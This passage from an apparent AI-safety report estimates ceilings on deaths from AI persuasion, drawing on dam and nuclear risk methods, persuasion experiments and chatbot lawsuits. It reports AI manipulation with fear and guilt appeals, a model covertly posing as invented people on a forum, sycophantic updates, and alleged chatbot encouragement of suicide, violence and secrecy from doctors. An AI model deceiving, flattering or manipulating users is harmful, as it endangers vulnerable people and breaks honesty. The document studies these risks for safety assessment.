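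Dam engineers have faced a similar problem for about a century. A dam that fails in a flood may kill everyone in the valley below, so engineers want to know the heaviest rain that could fall on the land upstream. In the 1940s, US agencies standardised a method for calculating this figure, the probable maximum precipitation. An earlier name, "maximum possible precipitation", gave the impression that a dam built to that standard had no risk of failure. Salas, Anderson and Papalexiou report in *PMP and Climate Variability and Change* that hydrologists abandoned the name after new storms forced them to revise the figures.

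Meteorologists start with a catalogue of extreme storms, decide which of them could have occurred over the dam's catchment, and move those there on the map. They then increase each storm's rainfall in proportion to the most moisture the air there could hold, and adjust for mountains. The estimate comes from the worst of the resulting storms.

A ceiling on persuasion would need the same steps. An analyst would take the worst historical events, decide which of them could happen among a model's users, and scale them up to allow for worse conditions. Hydrologists have struggled with the second step. A storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in 1942 dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours, and the rainfall ceiling for the eastern United States depends largely on how far from Smethport meteorologists think such a storm could occur. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation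 Estimation* (2024) reports that several states recently obtained ceilings 20–60% below the federal ones, largely by limiting where they assumed storms like this could occur. Deciding whether an event like Jonestown could happen among the users of a shopping assistant requires the same kind of judgement, with less science to support it.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found no observational support for an upper limit on rainfall. Storms have exceeded the official maximums, and rough calculations suggest that the current maximums have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of being exceeded in any year. The committee therefore proposed redefining the probable maximum as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded". A severity ceiling defined this way would be a point on an exceedance curve.

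Under the new definition, somebody has to choose the probability. The old definition hid this choice by treating the chance of failure as zero. The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, one or two would fail annually on average, which the committee thinks the public would not accept.

Hydrologists cannot fit the new curve to their storm catalogue because of how the storms were collected. Investigators went to places where something extreme had happened and measured the water in whatever containers had been left outside. The resulting catalogue captures extremes well but gives little information about how often they occur, so the National Academies conclude that it cannot support a statistical analysis of extreme values. A list of notorious persuaders has the same defect. Their long-term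 solution for storms is to simulate huge numbers of them with physics-based climate models, but there is no comparable model of how a prophecy spreads through a population.

### The maximum credible accident

Nuclear regulators in the United States started with ceilings too. Designers of early reactors had to show that a plant could survive a set of "maximum credible accidents", such as a major pipe rupture. These included a loss of outside power but not a meteor strike (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Engineers used judgement to decide which accidents were credible because they had no good way to calculate probabilities.

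For two decades, the containment building made this approach convincing, because even the worst accident would release no radiation to the public if the building held. In 1966, however, experts reviewing two large new reactors realised that a melting core might have enough energy to break through the containment. Nobody had refuted the old analysis for small reactors, but reactors had grown until one of its premises no longer held. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that reactor safety "became 'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic'" (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Engineers now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

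In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed an alternative to judging safety by the single worst accident. He plotted the size of a radioactive release against its probability and drew a line that no accident should cross. He made the line steeper for large releases because he thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Regulators could draw a similar line for AI persuasion, with a lower tolerable probability for each higher death toll.

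Early estimates of the probability of reactor accidents were very unreliable. In the mid-1960s, one estimate put major accidents at no more than one in 500 years of operation, while another gave a chance between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. Later, the manufacturer General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance were below one in 400 trillion. The regulator's staff thought the shutdown system would fail about once in every 1,000 times it was needed, a difference of a factor of about 400 billion. Confirming even a one-in-10-million chance would have taken generations of operation.

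Regulators finally published a full probabilistic study in 1975. By its own account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disavowed the study's executive summary after critics fiercely attacked the calculations. Two months after that decision, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. It began with a small loss of coolant, which operators then made worse. The NRC notes that the study had identified both small coolant losses and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns. Analysts who look only at the worst credible accident can easily miss small failures like these, whereas a probabilistic study has to work through them. This made the study useful even though its overall probabilities were unreliable.

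### The case for a ceiling

One good reason engineers have for defending ceilings is that nature may impose a limit. The air over a valley can hold only so much water, and winds can bring in more only so fast. The hydrologist Robert Horton made a similar argument early in the twentieth century. The National Academies find no support for a limit in the evidence, but they call the question unsettled.

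Ceilings are also simple. A dam builder can design to one number, an inspector can check it, and neither has to decide how many deaths are acceptable. In the 1940s, agencies and engineering societies agreed that they needed such a common standard. The history of nuclear estimates strengthens this reason for using ceilings, because an unsupported but precise probability can mislead people more than a rough ceiling does.

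The strongest defence of ceilings is that they can be conservative. Hydrologists deliberately increase the rainfall from past storms when they estimate a ceiling, and the National Academies accept that this provides a plausible safety factor, even though its scientific basis is weak. Most dam owners have excellent safety records. A ceiling that storms exceed once in 100,000 years is not a true maximum, but it may still be good enough for building dams.

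A developer could copy this by setting the ceiling above the worst event on the list, using the power law to calculate how far above. Suppose a systematic search finds 20 events that satisfy the narrow rule, the worst of which killed 1,000 people. For the next event to have only a 0.1% chance of exceeding the ceiling, the ceiling would have to be about 13,000 deaths if α is 1.5, 48,000 if it is 1, and 2.3 million if it is 0.5. If the developer expects only 0.1 events in the window, the first two figures fall to about 2,800 and 4,800, which are still above 2,000 deaths. So multiplying the worst past death toll by a realistic safety factor would probably give a ceiling too high to show that the model is safe.

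### Whether persuasion has a limit of its own

The argument from physical limits would help a developer more, but persuasion has no general physical limit. Fraud does have a limit, because a swindler cannot take more than the victims own or can borrow. If a service reaches 10,000 people who could each lose at most $50,000, its users' direct losses cannot exceed $500 million. This limit depends only on the number of users and how much each can lose, so it holds however persuasive the model is.

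Human resistance, the obvious candidate for a ceiling on deaths, lowers the exceedance curve by making large events less common, but it doesn't provide a point where the curve stops. Most people resisted even the mild requests in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey, but nearly everyone at the Jonestown settlement died. Jones had spent years selecting his followers, and doubters had more chances to leave before the final evening than on it. The number of people living in the settlement was the main limit on the death toll.

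Another possible limit is the leader's time. One leader and a few trusted helpers may not be able to isolate and supervise many more than 1,000 people. The three events under the narrow rule are not enough to establish this, and the Xhosa cattle-killing counts against it, because people passed Nongqawuse's prophecy between homesteads without any leader supervising them. Even if this limit held for human leaders, it would not apply to a model that can hold many conversations at once.

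The population reached is not a firm limit either, because most victims of a war may never have listened to the person who started it. The number of people alive is the only ceiling that needs no further assumptions. Cirillo and Taleb needed it to make the average finite, and raising it from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increased their shadow mean only from 36.9 million to 40.4 million deaths. No war in their data killed more than 19% of the world's population.

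There could still be a lower maximum that nobody has noticed. A curve with a distant maximum looks almost identical to one without a maximum until events come close to that maximum. A record with no events near the maximum cannot show where it is, so a developer who claims one has to explain what would stop the harm from growing past it.

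## Whether AI persuasion stays within the human range

A limit drawn from human persuaders applies to a model only if the model persuades no better than the best of them (premise 4). In typed conversation, recent models have beaten debaters and professional fundraisers. Those opponents did not include extreme persuaders like Jim Jones, so the results are only indirect evidence about premise 4.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

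In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments, for which they committed to their methods and main analyses before collecting data. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 typed conversations. They were not told whether their partner was a human persuader, an AI model trying to persuade them or, as a control, an AI model discussing something neutral.

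The 295 human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

Three of the experiments dealt with British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, the AI models moved participants 13.9 points further than the control conversation did and 6.0 points further than the debaters did. In the third, the canvassers moved participants by 6.9 points, and the AI moved them 5.9 points further than that.

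The fourth experiment tested whether people would give away money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had worked for. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much (nearly three times in the paper's June version). These are tiny sums, and the researchers had only just given participants the money. In the firm's real fundraising for the charity, donors gave an average of about £36.50 each.

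Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation.

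This fading is somewhat reassuring for a developer, because a movement needs followers who stay persuaded. But it doesn't help if people act before the effect fades. An investor who transfers their savings the same evening has lost them, even if they change their mind about the investment a month later.

### How much of the advantage is speed

Before the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still lost to the AI, but they tied with a version whose replies were limited to roughly the length and speed of their own messages.

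| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI restricted to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

With less room for facts, the restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect among the human and AI groups. After adjusting for that number, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders.

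Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner who made more false claims. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but they were no more persuasive in those conversations than in the rest.

The tie makes it hard to separate premise 4, which is about skill, from premise 5, which corrects for scale. Writing 294 words in under a second could count as skill or scale. If it counts as skill, the model already outperforms the experts, at least in typed conversation. If it counts as scale, this experiment doesn't contradict premise 4, but the correction for scale must cover the pace of each conversation as well as the number of conversations. A developer who treated speed as scale when defending premise 4, but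 then corrected only for the number of users, would leave speed out of the safety case.

The AI's speed may matter less against the persuaders in the historical record, who mostly spoke. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. People talk at around 150 words a minute, so a preacher could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, not far short of the length of one of the AI's messages. Part of the advantage the experiments measured may therefore come from the AI writing faster than people type.

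Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may be either more or less persuasive in speech or face to face than in text. The June version of their paper, which Import AI (2026) quoted, called AI a more capable "conversational persuader" than the experts. The November version limits that conclusion to text.

### Older models and manipulative tactics

Earlier models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found that the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between studies, so the average may hide real advantages for models in some studies and for people in others.

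This only weakly supports premise 4 today. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025, and those studies tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the twelve estimates came from single messages, so the model could not answer objections.

Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation used a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, but it compared the model with information cards, so it can't show whether the model is inside the human range. The study does show that a count of manipulative messages reveals little about their effect. In one condition, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal without asking for such tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone.

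In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when the prompt asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. The additional attempts made no significant difference to what participants believed or did. In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate made the model more influential on some measures. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a model that rarely tries to manipulate people would fail to influence them.

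The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Without instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences about health supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it dull to talk to, and that the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, may have been unusually convincing.

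Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other people and sowing doubt about the participant's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, because the model may have used appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting.

Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. This matters for premise 4 because two of the three events under the narrow rule took place in Uganda and Kenya, and none of these studies was designed to test people there.

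### Why the effects are hard to see outside the laboratory

If AI models can out-argue professionals, their influence should perhaps be easier to see. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments. Linch's best guess, held with moderate uncertainty, is that current AI is more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. This estimate uses a broad definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new religions. A chat about British policy tests none of these, so the estimate can be right even though the AI won every contest with the debaters.

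In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) attributes the gap mainly to attention. Experimenters pay people to listen, whereas a political campaign has to get their attention first. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly transform politics.

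The shortage of attention protects people less when they start the conversation themselves. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that American candidates are trying to influence what chatbots say about them, because voters consult chatbots before they vote. One candidate for a transit board in the Denver area arranged profiles of himself and his opponents on an election website so that chatbots would recognise the race existed. Marketplace also quotes David Rand of Cornell University, whose team found that conversations of about six minutes had three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement.

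A safety case for a chatbot covers a model that is already talking to its users, so the developer has no reason to assume they won't pay attention to it.

The absence of an AI-driven catastrophe is weak evidence about whether a model can match the worst human persuaders. The narrow record has three events in the 45 years from 1978 to 2023, or one every 15 years. If AI models had been causing such events at that rate for the past three years, the chance of seeing none would be about 82%.

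Experiments may also understate what models can do, a problem known as under-elicitation. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Contractors for OpenAI rated the model's arguments and placed it at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. Researchers in Zurich then let it argue covertly on the forum itself, where it posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and reached about the 98th percentile. The two tests measured success differently, so the gap doesn't show how much the lies helped.

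The Zurich experiment is also a reason to distrust impressions of how much AI persuasion there is. Forum members argued with a machine without knowing it, and they found out because the researchers told the moderators afterwards, which someone running an influence campaign would not do. Hidden campaigns could therefore have effects that nobody has traced to AI, though this possibility is not evidence that the effects are large.

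Training can improve a model's results more directly. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain and 19 models, in which additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect more than using a larger model did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave existing models a persuasive strategy in their prompts but did not train them for the task, so their figures don't reflect the fine-tuning that an inability argument requires. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, does not allow the team to share most of the transcripts, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

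### The mismatch with historical persuaders

The most harmful persuaders on record worked on their followers for months or years, while the debaters and canvassers had a few minutes with a stranger. Outperforming the debaters and canvassers does not show that the model is more persuasive than Jim Jones, who might not have been unusually good at writing arguments about British policy.

Hackenburg and colleagues' data suggest that the test misses whatever made people like Jones exceptional. They estimate that individual persuaders within a group typically differed by only 0.7 points. If ability followed a bell curve with that spread, the AI would be more than eight standard deviations above the average debater, beyond any human who has ever lived. Yet most self-declared prophets attract hardly anyone, while Jones took about a thousand people to the jungle. Perhaps he was more patient than other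 preachers, better at choosing followers, or luckier in his circumstances, none of which would show up in a 14-minute chat.

No one yet knows how much a year of conversations with an AI would change a person's views. In the follow-up, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained. If monthly conversations each had a lasting effect of that size and the effects added up, a person would move by about 23 points in a year. But a second conversation might add nothing if it only repeated arguments the person had already considered.

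One result points to the lower figure. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. Claude was more persuasive overall, but its influence waned over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. A quiz gives a persuader little chance to become a friend or confidant, so the result may be weak evidence about long relationships.

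Jones also controlled what his followers heard by moving them to a remote settlement. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could influence a person, their close allies and their social media at the same time, without moving anyone. That would give it an advantage that a one-to-one experiment cannot detect. The argument concerns future systems, and no measurements support it so far.

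If a developer accepts that its model is somewhat more persuasive than people, scaling the ceiling up to match would be arbitrary, because the result depends on which effect is used for the comparison. In the two experiments with canvassers, the AI changed opinions about 1.9 times as much as the canvassers did and increased donations about 3.2 times as much. Multiplying the narrow record's maximum of about 1,000 deaths by 1.9 gives 1,900, just below the 2,000 at which OpenAI's threshold for severe harm may begin. Multiplying it by 3.2 gives 3,200, well above that level. Nothing in the experiments suggests that deaths rise in proportion to either effect.

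Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effect on people's attitudes did not predict its effect on their behaviour, and fact-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. An AI's measured ability to change attitudes may therefore be of limited use to someone who wants followers to do something drastic.

### Tests that could place a model above or below the range

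A contest lasting months would provide strong evidence against premise 4 if a model persuaded more people to do something that required sacrifice than some of the best human recruiters or negotiators did with comparable groups. The goal could be harmless or even beneficial, such as giving up smoking. If the model's lead also grew with time, a developer could no longer argue that human skill catches up in long relationships.

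To support the premise, a developer would need evidence that the model loses persuasion contests against humans. The test would have to use a version trained specifically to persuade, let the humans speak as well as type, and cover several countries and subjects. A model that still lost clearly to ordinary professionals would very probably also be less persuasive than the most harmful persuaders in history. A loss is therefore more informative than a win, because a model that beats professionals may or may not be more persuasive than someone like Jones. Recent models have mostly won the published contests.

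Average results would not be enough, because a destructive movement can grow from a few unusually receptive people. If none of 1,000 participants became devoted to the model, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. But a persuader could gather about 900 followers from a city of a million by winning over fewer than one person in 1,000.

The closer a test comes to the historical cases, the harder it is to justify. Researchers can't cut participants off from their families for a year to see whether an AI takes control of their lives. Even a milder study has a problem with consent, because participants can't agree to let an AI try to draw them into a harmful group unless they are told about it, and telling them puts them on their guard. Explaining everything afterwards may undo ten minutes of persuasion, but perhaps not several months of it.

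Ethical limits also explain the low stakes in Akbulut and colleagues' studies, where even the charities, investment funds and supplements were fictitious. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test more sensitive topics ethically, including deeply held personal beliefs.

Using simulated participants would avoid the risk to people, but they behave differently from real participants. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with real participants.

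## Adjusting the estimate for AI's scale

A model that persuades no better than a gifted preacher can still reach far more people. OpenAI says that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, whereas about a thousand followed Jim Jones to Guyana. Premise 5 of the argument from human precedent is that analysts can correct a historical limit for this difference in audience size. To do so, they must know how many of the extra listeners would act, and whether the extra deaths would come in many small events or one large one.

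### Four factors behind expected harm

An analyst can write the expected harm from persuasion as a product:

E = R × p × a × h

- R is the number of people the model reaches.
- p is the share of them that it persuades.
- a is the share of the persuaded who act.
- h is the average harm that each act does.

If a campaign reaches 10 million people and persuades one in 10,000 of them, and one in 100 of those persuaded kills one person, the expected harm is 10 deaths.

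AI changes R the most. A preacher can speak to only one audience at a time, for a limited number of hours, while a developer can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. Each user can also come back every day, which increases exposure per person. AI changes p less. In the experiments with canvassers, its effect was roughly two to three times that of the human professionals.

Nobody knows how AI affects a. Jones's followers lived together under his supervision, whereas most chatbot users are alone, with nobody there to press them into acting or to talk them out of it. As long as users have only ordinary means, h should stay about the same.

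The factors also depend on each other. People chose to follow Jones, so his audience was unusually receptive. If a company doubles its users by signing up people who want help with spreadsheets, it doubles R but lowers the average p.

The product is only an average, so ten expected deaths could mean ten separate deaths or a 1% chance of an event that kills 1,000.

### More attempts and larger events

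If a thousand copies of a model each try to found a small sect, there are more attempts, but none is larger than a human one. One copy that gathers a thousand times as many followers into a single movement would instead make the event larger without adding attempts.

The power law from the earlier tail estimates shows what extra attempts do. The share of events that reach size x is (x/x_min)^(−α), so among n events the expected number that reach it is n × (x/x_min)^(−α). The typical largest event is the size that one event in the list reaches on average. Setting the expected number to 1 gives:

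x_largest = x_min × n^(1/α)

Multiplying the number of independent attempts, n, by c makes the typical largest event c^(1/α) times as large. The table shows the result for c = 100.

| Tail exponent α | Growth of the typical largest event | A typical largest event of 1,000 deaths becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 10 million |
| 1 | 100 times | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10 times | 10,000 |

The growth is about 28 times with the exponent fitted to terrorist attacks (1.38) and about 970 times with the exponent fitted to wars (0.67). A ceiling based on the worst past event therefore becomes too low as attempts multiply, even if no single attempt is more effective than a human one.

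By contrast, a hundred times as many attempts produce, on average, a hundred times as many events above a fixed threshold h*, whatever α is. If each event instead becomes k times larger, the expected number above h* rises by a factor of k^α, as long as h*/k is still above the minimum event size. For events ten times larger, that factor is about 3 when α is 0.5, 10 when α is 1, and 100 when α is 2.

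### Why copies of one model are not independent

The formula for the largest event assumes that attempts are independent. That is roughly true of human prophets, who differ in doctrine, talent and luck. It is less true of copies of a model, which have the same weights and often the same instructions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week on the Claude.ai chatbot, and about 60% of them used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

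A shared flaw can therefore turn many small events into one large one. Suppose a chatbot has a million vulnerable users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of what it tells them. If those risks are independent, one person dies on average, and 50 deaths are practically impossible. Now suppose the chatbot is normally harmless, but an update has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that raises each user's risk to one in 10,000. The average is still one death, but there is a 1% chance that about 100 people die.

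On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company began rolling it back three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the same fault affected people across the service at once, which would not happen with human preachers who work independently.

A model that pursued a harmful goal could go further and send users of different copies to the same place.

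Correlation can also make the worst case less severe. If 100 attempts succeed or fail together, they amount to one attempt with 100 times the toll. When α is 2, that toll is ten times the typical largest toll from 100 independent attempts. When α is 0.5, it is one hundredth of the typical largest, because one of the independent attempts would probably be far larger than the rest. A developer has to know both α and the degree of correlation to tell which case applies.

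### Multiplying by the ratio of audiences

The simplest correction for scale is to multiply a historical toll by the ratio of the AI's audience to the original one. ChatGPT has about 1.2 million times as many weekly users as Jonestown had residents, so 918 deaths becomes 1.1 billion. This calculation assumes that nearly every user is as committed as the people who followed Jones to Jonestown.

The figure is far too high because Jones's thousand followers were the few who remained after years of selection. Many more people had heard him preach but stayed in the United States. Most chatbot users also come for unrelated reasons. Software development alone made up about 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined.

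The same method can also give a figure that is too low. If α is below 1, a hundred times as many independent attempts make the typical largest event more than a hundred times as large. The ratio also counts listeners, but the victims may be other people. Most of the South Africans who died because President Mbeki's government delayed AIDS treatment had probably never read the dissidents he listened to.

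A fairer comparison would count everyone who heard any would-be prophet, including the ones who failed. All the world's preachers, healers and gurus together produced three events under the narrow rule in 45 years, so their combined audience was already very large.

### How banks rescale each other's losses

Banks have a similar problem with operational losses, which come from outside events or from failures of processes, systems or staff, such as a rogue trader or a mis-sold mortgage. Each bank has had few large losses, so it uses other banks' data and adjusts them to its own size.

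Shih, Samad-Khan and Medapa (2000), in *Is The Size Of An Operational Loss Related To Firm Size?*, tested how that adjustment should work. They assumed that a loss L depends on the firm's revenue V as follows:

L = V^s × (everything else)

If s were 1, a firm with twice the revenue would suffer losses twice as large. Shih and colleagues' ordinary regression gave an s of 0.15. They then reweighted the data because losses varied more widely at large firms than at small ones, and s rose to 0.23. With an s between 0.15 and 0.23, a firm with 100 times the revenue would suffer a loss only two to three times as large. In the ordinary regression, revenue explained about 5% of the variation in losses. Shih and colleagues suspected that most of the rest came from the type of business, management competence and the quality of internal controls.

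If the harm from persuasion grew with the audience in the same way, going from a thousand followers to 1.2 billion users would make an event about 8 to 25 times larger. A death toll like Jonestown's would rise to about 7,500 to 23,000, far below 1.1 billion but well above OpenAI's older threshold. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the banking data, in which no firm is a million times larger than another.

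An average relationship between size and loss can also hide what happens to the largest losses. *Operational loss scaling by exposure indicators* (Cope and Labbi, 2008) looked for such differences using quantile regression, which estimates the effect of bank size separately for small, typical and large losses. *A scaling model for severity of operational losses* (Ganegoda and Evans, 2012) found that size matters a good deal in the tail. The tail exponent falls as banks grow, and it can drop below 1 for very large banks. An analyst who corrects for scale but keeps the exponent from small human sects may therefore be using the wrong loss distribution.

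Later data suggest the opposite of what Shih and colleagues found. *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* (Curti, Frame and Mihov, 2020) uses confidential reports of 299,673 losses at 38 large American banking groups between 2001 and 2016. A group with 1% more assets had 1.2% more in total losses, so a group twice the size lost about 2.3 times as much. The largest groups had more losses, a higher average loss, and a greater number of extreme losses.

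The studies disagree partly because Shih and colleagues measured the size of a single loss, while Curti and colleagues measured all of a bank's losses in a quarter. A large bank can have many more losses than a small one, even if each loss is only slightly bigger. In Curti and colleagues' study, the effect of size came mainly from failures towards clients and faulty products, a category that made up almost 80% of the money lost. In one case, the five largest mortgage servicers in the United States settled claims of abuse for $25 billion.

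That difference probably carries over to AI. When a chatbot talks one user into violence, the number of people that user kills does not depend on how many other users the chatbot has. The small exponents are plausible for events like this, as they are for a fraud at a single branch. A flaw in the model is more like a faulty mortgage product, because everyone who uses it is exposed, and the harm can grow in proportion to the number of users or faster. An analyst who applied the small exponents to both kinds of event would underestimate the harm from model flaws, which matter most for a catastrophe.

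### How many people chatbots reach, and how often conversations go wrong

ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion a year later, according to OpenAI figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). A developer who wrote a one-year safety case in October 2025 using that month's figure would have understated the audience a year later by a third. Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI* that 250 million people a week now speak or dictate to ChatGPT, so experiments that use only typed conversation no longer cover everything users do with it.

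Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, provide the best figures on how conversations go wrong. They had one of Anthropic's models rate 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human rater's. The study distinguishes potential for harm from signs that some harm had occurred.

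| What the raters looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality: the model confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort action: the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

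Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice rarely return to tell it. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, they estimate that 76,000 have severe potential to distort reality. The same calculation gives 18,000 in which users would show signs of having acted against their own values.

These rates can't be used directly in the formula for expected harm because they are per conversation, not per person. If each user has 100 conversations a year and distorted beliefs occur at random across conversations, nearly 5% of users would adopt at least one in a year. The share could be many times smaller if the same few users account for most of the cases. Most of the acts were also far from lethal. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then felt that the words weren't their own.

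The rates also don't describe a model that is trying to persuade anyone. The most common problem was flattery, in which Claude agreed with what users already believed, and many users sought that agreement. The researchers screened out conversations with users who showed malicious intent, so we can't learn anything about propagandists from the sample. A model that tried to do harm could have much higher rates.

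### Deaths that families attribute to chatbots

Lawsuits give some idea of h, the harm per act. The claims in them are allegations, and OpenAI disputes at least some. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes several:

- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. A lawsuit claims that ChatGPT encouraged and convinced him to do it.
- A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. The widow of one victim claims that ChatGPT enabled the attack.
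- Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide. His parents claim that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and points to his misuse of the product.

In another case, Wan Bowen, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medicine. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule for stopping and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. No court has ruled on the claim.

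Each of these cases involves one or two deaths, as one would expect from people with ordinary means who act alone. Other cases may involve more. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits, some of which allege that ChatGPT helped users plan mass shootings, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). However, helping someone plan a shooting is different from persuading them to commit one.

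The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many deaths chatbots cause. A family can sue only if it finds the conversations, so lawsuits miss some cases. But about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have talked to it shortly before they died.

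### Harm without a single incident

If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year, more than died at Jonestown. The deaths would happen one at a time in many countries, so no single incident would come near the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in the Californian and New York statutes. Even a careful researcher would struggle to detect such a small rise.

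A historical record of persuasion-driven events is little help with such harm, because it contains only events large enough for somebody to notice. A developer could show that no event would exceed the worst in that record and still release a product that killed a thousand people a year.

Eight American state attorneys general took a different legal route in October 2026, when they sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and reinforced delusions. Geo News reports that they rely on consumer protection law and on the claim that OpenAI created a public nuisance. Neither requires a single large incident. The courts have not yet established whether the allegations are true.

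A safety case could cover dispersed harm by limiting E, the expected total harm over the deployment window, as well as the harm from single events. E is easier to estimate in one respect, because it does not depend on whether the copies fail together. A thousand people who each have a 1% chance of dying add ten expected deaths whether or not those chances are linked. The assessor would still have to decide how many scattered deaths are tolerable and weigh them against the deaths the product prevents.

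### What lowers the estimate

A chatbot can reach many people without influencing them much, which helps the developer's case. Users have limited attention and mostly decide what the conversation is about, so someone who wants a recipe will notice if the chatbot starts to preach. A model that tried to recruit every user would fail with nearly all of them, and newspapers would probably report it within a day.

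Friends, doctors, news sites and other chatbots also protect most users by contradicting what one model tells them. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states put ChatGPT's share of the American market at nearly half, which leaves about half to rival systems. This protection is weakest for people who have nobody else to talk to, or whom the model persuades to keep a secret, as Wan's parents allege.

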